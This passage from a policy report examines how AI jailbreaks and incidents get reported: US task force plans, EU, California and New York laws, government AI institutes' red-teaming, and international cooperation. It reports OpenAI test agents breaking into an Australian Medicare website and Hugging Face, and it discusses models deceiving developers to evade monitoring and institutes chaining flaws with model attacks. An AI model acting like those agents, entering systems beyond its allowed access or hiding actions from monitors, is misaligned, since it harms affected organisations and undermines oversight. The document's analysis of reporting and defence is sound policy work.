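Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is responsible for building a reporting system for AI companies, meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. This is the clearest federal plan so far for a channel that regularly receives reports of jailbreaks.

The plan leaves most of a coordination body's work undecided. If Anthropic reports a jailbreak that also works on Google's models, someone has to decide whether Google receives the working example and how soon. The system may also be open only to companies, in which case a university researcher would still have to persuade each developer to accept a report. If the system only sends reports to the government, companies would not get the benefit they get from an exchange, which is learning about flaws in one another's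 models.

Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies and Michael works for the Defense Department, so the choice of hosts creates the same conflict of interest that the NSA had when it reviewed cryptography papers. The conflict is worse for transferable flaws, which may exist in both American and foreign models. Companies will be more willing to hand over working examples if a published rule limits what officials may do with them.

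### Pressure to report without a legal duty

In the week of the task force's first meeting, its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Attendees did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites. Companies therefore knew that late reports could anger the government, but they had no published deadline or definition of a reportable event.

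The administration has given mixed signals about whether it will go further. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that in September the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Scott Kupor, another vice chair, later emphasised existing law. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* reports that he planned to work with the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission to hold companies to the accord. Legal experts warned that this would be difficult because product liability and anti-hacking laws were not written with AI models in mind.

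The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. The task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It will also write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct and judging companies' compliance. This link to prosecutors could help victims when a criminal group is using a jailbreak, but it could also discourage a company from reporting a flaw that reveals the company's carelessness, unless the reporting system limits when officials may pass reports to prosecutors.

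Supporters of a legal duty to report can point to the Hugging Face breach, which state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Representative Nathaniel Moran has proposed an AI Incident Reporting Act. It would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches or safety incidents (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages*). Reports would go to a civilian department instead of the Pentagon or an intelligence agency.

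### CISA's reduced role

Trump gave CISA no visible role in the task force when he announced it, as *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported the next day. The task force is supposed to coordinate the government's work with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society. CISA already works with many of the same operators, runs the partnership that produced the AI playbook and funds the CVE catalogue of software flaws. Without CISA, the task force has to rebuild some of these relationships or borrow them.

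The administration has kept CISA in some roles. Executive Order 14409 made it one of the agencies that the Treasury must consult about the clearinghouse, and one of three that lead the early-access framework. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who works in the White House, run the task force's working group on the accord. Part of CISA's problem is that it lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. A larger role would not have helped much without people to verify reports and contact developers.

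Moving the work elsewhere does not solve the staffing problem, because the new host needs people with the same skills. If Michael's system opens at the Defense Department, companies reporting there may also lack the protection from lawsuits they would have through Homeland Security.

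## Laws that require AI developers to report incidents

The federal channels are voluntary or still being planned, but the European Union (EU), California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to report certain incidents. These laws mainly cover events that have already harmed people, so a developer that learns of a new jailbreak usually has no duty to report it. They also require developers to notify an authority, but not the affected organisation. In 2026 OpenAI took at least four weeks to tell the Australian government that one of its AI agents had entered a government website.

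### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this category. Under Article 55, which Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces, providers of these models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, and to national authorities where appropriate. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

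The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

"Without undue delay" leaves the number of days open, so a code of practice supplies deadlines. Developers can choose whether to follow the code, but the duty in the Act binds them either way. The law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The code's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets these limits for a first report, counted from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

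- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death; and
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law.

A developer must report an event as soon as it has a reasonable suspicion, even without proof, that its model was the cause. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, the model's role and the developer's response. The developer must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

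The final report must explain the root cause, including the inputs people used and how they got past the model's safeguards. So if a jailbreak contributed to the harm, the AI Office may receive a working example of it. The code's reporting rules have no procedure for sending that example to other developers whose models may have the same flaw.

The Commission's published template for these reports states that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. Act legal compares this to EU data protection law, where reporting a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty, but says it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

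### California and New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53 after the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

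Both legislatures gave nearly the same reason for making reports compulsory. The major developers had already begun to publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them provided consistent and sufficient information.

Both laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
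- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass harm, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

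The table compares the three laws. "Large" developers in the two states are those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates.

| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same developers, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
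| Trigger | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
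| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets and sensitive security information | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for large developers only |

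A smaller company that trains a sufficiently large model has the same duty to report in both states but faces no fine under these laws for failing to do so.

The confidentiality rules still let officials share reports with each other. California's office can send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's office can send them to other government bodies, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* directs it to consider informing the state's attorney general. Neither law sets up a way to warn other developers. Each office will publish a yearly summary without company names, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

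Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. California already runs a confidential portal for these reports, described on the state emergency office's page for its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from others, so a university researcher who submits one has no assurance that someone will read it.

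New York also requires large developers to register with the new office, name three contacts and share the office's running costs. A list of these contacts would help a coordinator, since finders often cannot work out whom to tell, but the contacts are only required to answer inquiries from the government.

Both states allow a federal system to replace their own reports. Either office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict, and a developer can then declare that it will follow it instead. After that declaration, breaking the federal standard also breaks state law, so a voluntary federal guideline could become binding without any action by Congress. New York would still ask for a copy of each report.

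### A new attack that has harmed nobody

Suppose a university team finds a jailbreak that gets a leading model to give expert help with a chemical weapon. The team tells the developer, and there is no sign that anyone has used the jailbreak to hurt people.

The developer would almost certainly not have to report the jailbreak in California or New York. The jailbreak may well create a catastrophic risk as the laws define it, but the duty to report begins only when such a risk causes harm. If a criminal used the jailbreak to poison five people, the developer could still argue that no catastrophic risk had materialised, because the definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Developers also do not have to report the theft of a model's weights unless it leads to death or injury, even though thieves could remove the safeguards and use the model for years.

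Deception is the only reporting trigger that requires no harm. If an attacker manipulated an AI agent into hiding its actions from the developer's monitoring, the agent would be using deception against the developer on someone else's instructions, and neither law specifies whether that counts. If the developer's own red team found the problem in a test designed to provoke deception, the exception for such tests would apply.

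SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even before anyone is hurt. A dangerous jailbreak that the company refuses to fix might qualify. The protection does not cover the university team, and it does not require the company to report the danger.

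Developers would not have to report this jailbreak in the EU either. The European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance for a different group of AI systems that the Act contains no duty to report mere "incidents". The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The jailbreak might fit that description, but developers have to report near misses only as part of a pattern connected with a serious incident. The rule about reasonable suspicion does not require a report either, because it concerns whether the model caused an event, and no event has occurred here.

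Some attacks are harder to classify under the EU rules. If a tester's jailbreak led an AI agent to break into a real company's computers without lasting damage, the code's five-day deadline for cyberattacks would appear to apply. But the Act's definition of a serious incident does not list a cybersecurity breach as a harm in its own right, and the Act's definitions override the code's where they conflict. An attack that makes an assistant reveal a stranger's medical records could breach fundamental rights law and require a report within 15 days, though probably not if the records were invented.

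Developers that follow the code must also keep their reports on each model's risks up to date. A serious jailbreak could require a revision if it undermined the developer's case for releasing the model, so the AI Office may learn of it this way. The reporting duty in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does not depend on injury, but it would not cover the university team's discovery either, because nobody has exploited it.

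The gap partly reflects how policymakers and researchers think about incident reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) covers only safety and rights incidents that AI causes. It excludes security incidents in which outsiders compromise a model, though it notes that the two can be related. A system built to count harms can show that safeguards failed, but too late to give defenders the early warning that a coordinator would try to provide.

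### How long voluntary notice took in 2026

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 give some idea of how quickly a company gives notice when it can choose the date. OpenAI's agents were the attackers in both, but OpenAI still had to decide whom to tell and how soon, as any developer must after learning of an attack on its own model.

The first concerned a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. All but the last of the dates below come from government emails and text messages that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises. The last comes from SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

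| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the website |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 23 September | The public hears about it |

OpenAI did not notice the incident when it happened. Its staff found it up to 54 days later, while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. The company told the Australian government at least 29 days after finding it, and the public learned of it about two weeks after that.

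Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called its way of giving notice "unacceptable", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The company had sent the notice to an inbox for security tips from the public. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent reached personal information, and Services Australia rated the incident as low impact, which may explain why neither side acted urgently.

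The government also lost time. Services Australia's staff first saw the email about a day and a half after it arrived. They confirmed the problem on 15 September and took the website offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, a government body, did not hear about it until 19 September. By then officials were worried that OpenAI would announce the incident before they were ready. Services Australia's security chief planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement, an embargo that a coordination body would have had ready.

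The second incident, the break-in at Hugging Face, took place between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly before the end of the month. The company acted much faster than in the first incident, but it had less freedom to choose when to disclose because Hugging Face had already made the break-in public.

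OpenAI later set itself deadlines for publicly disclosing incidents. According to news reports that an Australian ministerial aide shared on 18 September, the company had disclosed six more incidents overseas. It had also promised to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. The reports the aide quoted did not mention a deadline for telling the affected organisation.

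Two incidents at one company are not enough to establish how developers in general behave. They are also incidents that became public, and the record might omit a company that quietly warned a victim the next day.

### The case for a duty and the industry's reply

Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, said that incident reports had to be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had failed on these points. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian news article based on Australian reporting, quotes him. A law can set these standards by specifying a deadline, the required contents and the recipient. Without such a law, a company can spend weeks deciding whether an incident is serious enough to report, while the people who could fix the vulnerability do not know it exists.

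A legal deadline might have led OpenAI to report the Medicare incident at least two weeks before the actual email. Counted from the day OpenAI recorded the incident, New York's 72-hour limit would have expired by 15 August at the latest, the EU code's five-day limit by 17 August, and California's 15-day limit by 27 August. However, deadlines that start at discovery would not have recovered the weeks before OpenAI noticed the incident, and they would start later or never for a company that searches its records less thoroughly.

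None of the three laws would clearly have helped Australia. Nobody was killed or injured, so the incident would not have been reportable on those grounds in California or New York. Arnold and Llerena reached a similar conclusion about the state laws and the Hugging Face incident. The EU code covers serious cyberattacks, but a low-impact breach in Australia may not qualify. Even a valid report would have gone to an office in Sacramento, New York or Brussels, and these laws would not have required that office to tell the Australian government. The delays are therefore a stronger argument for a duty to warn the affected organisation than for another duty to inform a regulator.

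The industry's main reply, made by the Frontier Model Forum, is that companies will share less with each other if sharing can trigger a duty to report. Under New York's law, for example, the 72-hour reporting period begins once a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and it could learn this from a competitor. If Microsoft warned Google that criminals had used Google's model to cause mass injury, the message could start that period. Google might then prefer to receive such warnings by telephone through its lawyers, or not to receive them.

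This concern is reasonable, but existing laws give it limited support because their reporting triggers are so narrow that ordinary exchanges of jailbreaks would rarely meet them. The concern would be stronger under a duty to report every newly discovered attack, since companies that share collections of jailbreaks could owe officials a report on each one. It would also apply if the federal reporting system covers jailbreaks and becomes mandatory.

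The Forum also warned against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. Under the EU code, developers can first report what they know and add the root cause later, while California and New York let developers amend a report. A short first notice would have been enough for Services Australia, which needed to know only that its website had a problem and whom to call for details.

Companies have a stronger complaint about how officials may use their reports. SB 53 keeps reports from the public, but it has no clause preventing the attorney general from using one as evidence against the company that sent it. Legislators could limit that use without weakening the reporting deadline.

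Australia has begun to consider its own reporting duty. In September, the government set up a taskforce to look for gaps in the law on reporting, enforcement and cyber defence, and to check whether OpenAI had broken any existing law. Government sources thought a breach was unlikely, according to The Insider. At the time, officials planned to introduce an AI safety bill before the end of 2026, but Information Age, writing after the documents came out in late November, expected the legislation in 2027.

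## Government AI institutes and cooperation between states

Legally required reports of AI incidents mostly reach an authority after someone has been harmed. The United States and the United Kingdom also have government institutes that attack AI models with the developers' consent and report the flaws they find. Both countries belong to an international network with eight other founding members, but its members mainly use it to compare testing methods. Governments share knowledge of attacks less easily, and they have only begun to discuss how to warn each other about AI incidents.

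### The testing agreements

The UK and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan set one up in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as technical government bodies without regulatory powers. They cannot order a company to hand over or repair a model. The British body is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one became CAISI in 2025.

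The institutes cannot compel anyone to cooperate, so they rely on agreements. In August 2024 the US institute signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under each, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A memorandum of this kind normally records what the parties intend to do without giving either a right to sue, so a developer can withdraw with little legal risk.

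In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already updated theirs. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted these five as all the major American developers, though the group excludes Amazon and Meta, both members of the Frontier Model Forum. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, the UK institute already worked with Anthropic and OpenAI, and Microsoft announced a similar agreement with it.

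Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Evaluators can then measure what a model would do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards. To measure how hard the safeguards are to bypass, evaluators need them switched on and, ideally, an explanation of how they work. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

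These agreements are separate from the early-access framework under Executive Order 14409.

### Flaws found and fixed

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes in detail CAISI's July 2025 tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI's team had early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown flaws that, under certain conditions, could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites.

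CAISI's staff first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, because other protections stood in the way. They then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI model, which worked about half the time. They reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. Software specialists working alone might have dismissed the flaws as harmless, so a coordinator that verifies such reports needs people who understand both software and models.

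The UK institute worked with OpenAI for longer. From May 2025 it tested the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with certain guardrails removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. OpenAI switched off some protections so that the testers could test others separately.

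The two teams met about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute tried again, sending more than a dozen detailed reports in all. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's engineering or the way it enforced its policies, and to others by retraining the filters that flag dangerous text. By the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that worked across many harmful requests. Its attempts also set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they found such an attack.

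OpenAI chose which results to describe and gives no success rates from before and after the repairs. The testers also had advantages that criminals lack, including immunity from account bans, so some of the reported flaws may have posed little practical danger. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both OpenAI and Anthropic provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. NIST says the tests led to concrete security improvements at both companies, but neither institute gives figures.

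Even so, this is much better treatment than most finders receive, including Barton-Cooper, who got only an automated reply from xAI.

In their accounts of this work, the institutes describe reporting findings to the company whose model they tested, but no procedure for warning other developers. An institute is well placed to give such warnings, because the same staff test competing models and could try a new attack on each of them. But developers grant unusually deep access partly because they trust the institute with knowledge of their models' weaknesses, and they might allow less if they expected a rival to learn about each flaw.

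### Who decides what to publish

In December 2024 the two institutes published an overview and a longer technical report on their joint test of OpenAI's o1 model (NIST, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*). They left most of the public explanation of the 2025 security flaws to the companies and referred readers to the companies' posts. NIST's announcements of the agreements do not specify who has the final say if an institute wants to publish and the developer objects.

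CAISI has since stopped publishing its test results. Members of Congress began asking why in August 2026, the Associated Press reported that November in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. By then the government had renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had no permanent director, and two former officials said the White House had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared officials might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

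Like the Frontier Model Forum, CAISI could publish totals and repair times without helping attackers. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI is still testing models as closely as it did in 2025. A developer also has to consider who will read its reports after the next change of leadership.

### The international network

Government institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States, which served as the first chair. The members later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

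At the launch, the members completed a trial joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. MeriTalk reports that the test covered general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucinations, in which a model makes claims that the text it was given does not support. Testing these topics does not require a secret attack. Anyone could download Llama, so the members did not need special access from Meta either.

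Later exercises dealt more directly with security. Singapore led a test of two open-weight models in ten languages, which included testing their resistance to jailbreaks. The members found that safeguards held up better in some languages than in others. Another exercise tested AI agents for risks including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. For this exercise, the members used tasks from public test sets and focused on how to run such tests properly rather than on how dangerous the models were.

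This work is useful because two institutes cannot compare their warnings if they measure different things. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI agents, told the Associated Press that earlier tests checked only an agent's final answer. An agent might book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way, which an evaluator would notice only by examining every step.

There is little public evidence that the international network's ten members share new working examples of attacks. The clearest cooperation on flaws is between the UK and the United States, which have shared intelligence closely since the Second World War. On the first day of the San Francisco meeting, the US institute announced a taskforce called TRAINS to test models for national security risks. Its initial members were all American agencies, including the NSA, CISA and ten national laboratories. The United States thus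 assigned its most sensitive testing to its own agencies and the comparison of methods to the network.

### Why attack knowledge stops at the border

Classification is one obstacle to sharing knowledge about attacks. If CAISI finds a jailbreak while testing a model in a classified facility, its staff may need permission before they can describe it to anyone without a security clearance. That could exclude foreign institutes and some of the developer's own engineers. The health officials who needed the H5N1 papers in 2012 would have had the same problem if the papers had been classified.

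Governments that exchange intelligence follow a rule that the recipient may not pass it to a third country without the sender's consent. Suppose the United States tells the UK institute that a criminal group is using a certain jailbreak, and British testers discover that it also works on a Japanese company's model. Before warning Japan, they have to get consent from the United States, or find the same flaw independently and be able to prove that they did. Intelligence agencies often reduce the delay by preparing a second version of a report that leaves out the source. An institute could do the same with AI flaws, for instance by naming the affected models and the remedy but not the group that used the attack.

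Commercial secrets also make sharing difficult. OpenAI gave the UK institute its safeguard prototypes and internal rules, and an explanation of why a particular jailbreak succeeded could reveal how those safeguards work. OpenAI may trust British officials with that information but not want it to reach eight other governments, some of which support competing companies. FIRST's Traffic Light Protocol could mark how widely each report may be shared, but governments would be free to ignore it.

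The members also have different powers. The AI Office represents the EU in the network, and Araujo and colleagues point out that it both regulates AI companies and evaluates models. A developer might report a weakness to a British institute that cannot punish it, but would not want the same report to reach an office that can fine it. Companies have a related worry in the United States, where evaluators from other agencies may take part in CAISI's tests. The NSA's conflict of interest also applies here, because the agency belongs to TRAINS. Written limits on who may see and use a finding would address both concerns.

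### The channel between the United States and China

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a broader "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

A channel for reporting incidents can be valuable even if neither side reveals anything technical. If an AI agent in an American company's test broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese officials might suspect a deliberate attack by the US government. A quick message that a test had gone wrong, with the agent's network addresses and a telephone number, could prevent retaliation and help the hospital stop the intrusion. OpenAI's agents have already accidentally entered computer systems in other countries.

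Exchanging knowledge of attacks would be much harder. Each government would suspect the other of using a reported flaw before fixing it, and under China's 2021 rules, software flaws already go to a ministry whose database is linked to an intelligence agency. It was also unclear in 2024 which Chinese institution could work with the American institute. China had an AI Safety Network, but Araujo and colleagues found that it lacked strong links to the government.

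Researchers and companies may be able to do more than governments here. An American who finds a jailbreak in a Chinese open-weight model can write to its developer without going through diplomatic channels, and China's rules allow a Chinese researcher to do the same with an American model. Those rules are a greater obstacle when a flaw affects both countries' models and the finder needs a foreign coordinator.

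The history of nuclear arms control also suggests caution about depending on one bilateral channel. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines the treaties under which the United States and Russia limited their nuclear weapons, inspected each other's sites and exchanged data. Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, mainly because of Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the weapons limits, but they could no longer check each other's compliance as well. A dispute over Taiwan or trade could shut down an AI channel in the same way.

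### An expert network in Paris

The Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit, is trying to bring together people outside this rivalry. Its Integrated Network for Trusted AI in Cyberspace (INTAiC) includes Microsoft, Orange Cyberdefense, the Cyber Threat Alliance and the Cloud Security Alliance, according to CyberScoop's *French nonprofit starts global intelligence and research hub for AI cyber threats*. Adrien Abecassis, who directs the forum's policy initiatives, argues that people who defend networks and people who secure AI systems have long worked separately, so evidence about threats is scattered between them.

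INTAiC has two main projects. One is a regularly updated guide to how AI is changing cyber threats, written for defenders and policymakers. The other will build a group of independent experts to assess the cyber capabilities of advanced models, with new ways to fund them. The forum also wants governments and businesses to form a coalition that can respond quickly to AI-related threats. It planned to brief the public on the network's progress at its annual conference in November 2026.

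The guide will cover broad trends in what attackers can do more than individual incidents, so INTAiC does not need to store working examples and can admit members from many countries. The guide is also mostly about people who use AI to attack computers. Someone who finds a new jailbreak would still need somewhere to report it, unless the planned coalition sets up a way to receive reports. If it does, it will face the same questions about trust and secrecy as the government institutes.

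### What a treaty body would add

All these arrangements depend on continued goodwill. A treaty could legally require governments to cooperate even after a change of leadership, and create a permanent body to check whether they do. Wasil and colleagues examined the nuclear arms treaties, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar export controls. They concluded that inspections had been vital to the nuclear and chemical bodies, and that the lack of them had undermined the biological convention. They also noted that treaty bodies attract members by offering benefits, such as help with civilian nuclear power.

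The IAEA, founded in 1957, had 178 member states when the paper was written. Its inspectors check that countries are not secretly building nuclear facilities and report to a board of 35 states. Thirteen of the seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the members elect the other 22 with regional balance in mind. The IAEA cannot impose sanctions, but its board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose them.

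Wasil and colleagues use Iran to illustrate the value and limits of this system. An Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear programme in 2002. IAEA inspectors then established that Iran had violated its obligations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme and close monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018, while the inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. Iran began to break its commitments as American sanctions increased. The inspectors gave rival governments a common set of facts but could not make either side keep the agreement.

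They could supply those facts because a nuclear weapon requires physical material. Enriching uranium takes industrial equipment, and inspectors can measure the uranium, seal its containers and compare the quantities with a country's records. A working jailbreak is a piece of text, so an official can copy it without leaving a gap in any inventory, and no search can prove that a government does not have it. Inspection could also spread the attack, since an inspector who reads the text learns how to carry it out.

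The IAEA monitors the materials and facilities governments would need to build nuclear weapons, rather than their knowledge of how the weapons work. The closest equivalents in AI are specialised chips, data centres and model weights. Wasil and colleagues suggest inspecting data centres or using hardware that alerts an international authority to unauthorised code. Such measures might reveal that a country was secretly training a dangerous model, but they would reveal very little about which attacks its intelligence agencies knew.

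The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer but discouraging match. Its members send annual reports about their laboratories, but nobody inspects the laboratories to verify the reports. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff while it was a member, and other countries learned the programme's full extent only after two scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992. A government that wanted to hoard knowledge of AI flaws would need only a small team with computers, which would be easier to hide. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add verification to the convention, arguing that a violator could still hide its work. Wasil and colleagues also cite American concerns about protecting companies' proprietary information, and AI developers would probably have the same concerns.

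A treaty body could still verify repairs. If a member reported a jailbreak, the body's staff could test it on every affected public model after an agreed period to see which developers had blocked it. They could also inspect dated records to check whether an institute had forwarded a warning on time. They could not discover flaws that governments never reported, and governments may withhold the ones their intelligence agencies value most.

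The IAEA also serves a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which fits this purpose better than the agency's inspections do. Governments adopted it in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It requires a state to warn, directly or through the IAEA, other countries that might be affected by a release of radiation. A comparable rule for AI could have required the US government to warn Australia about the Medicare incident once it knew, and could also cover dangerous transferable flaws. But a government has a strong reason to admit a nuclear accident, because its neighbours can detect the radiation. Staff at a Swedish power station noticed the fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident. A government would have less reason to report a jailbreak, because foreign instruments couldn't detect one that it kept secret.

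## Incentives to share under voluntary and binding rules

A government, a company or a lone researcher can easily keep an attack on an AI system secret, so a coordination body has to give each of them a reason to report it. Most existing arrangements started as voluntary agreements, and there are reasoned arguments for this. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain when such agreements last. Aviation and nuclear power have run voluntary schemes for decades, with considerable legal support.

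### The argument for a voluntary start

The argument has four premises:

1. No government agency yet has the expertise to judge findings about AI attacks and act on them.
2. Definitions of terms such as "incident" are unsettled, so a law would have to use vague ones.
3. Only the finder knows that a finding exists, so an authority cannot demand it.
4. People give sensitive findings only to a body they trust, and a new body has to earn that trust.

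If all four are true, officials under a legal duty to share would receive reports they cannot use and miss many of the findings they need. A voluntary agreement would give everyone time to build skills, definitions and trust.

Other technical industries have had the same shortage of expertise. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling observed that industries tend to police themselves where few people have the necessary skills and the government cannot match private salaries. But the American and British AI institutes have found flaws in OpenAI's products and helped to fix them, so some officials already have the skills, and a bigger budget would let the institutes hire more of them. An agency that leaves technical work to industry may also never learn to do it. The US Interior Department adopted many of the oil industry's recommended practices as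 regulations, and before the 2010 spill it had no meaningful rules on cementing a well.

Unsettled definitions are a problem mainly for new attacks. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will interpret a vague definition differently, which makes their reports hard to compare. Legislators can avoid this problem when an event has already done harm, as California and New York did by measuring the harm in deaths and dollars. A loose definition is more workable in a voluntary channel because nobody is fined for misinterpreting it. Participants can also test definitions that a law might later adopt.

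The premise about private knowledge is the most convincing. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) treats a company's security information as private and unverifiable, so outsiders can check only imperfectly whether it has shared everything. Cryptography review had this weakness because an author could choose not to submit a paper. Withheld information may still come out if a second team finds the same jailbreak or an employee reports it. But members of a voluntary agreement also cannot see what the others withhold, so the premise is also a reason to doubt that voluntary sharing will be complete.

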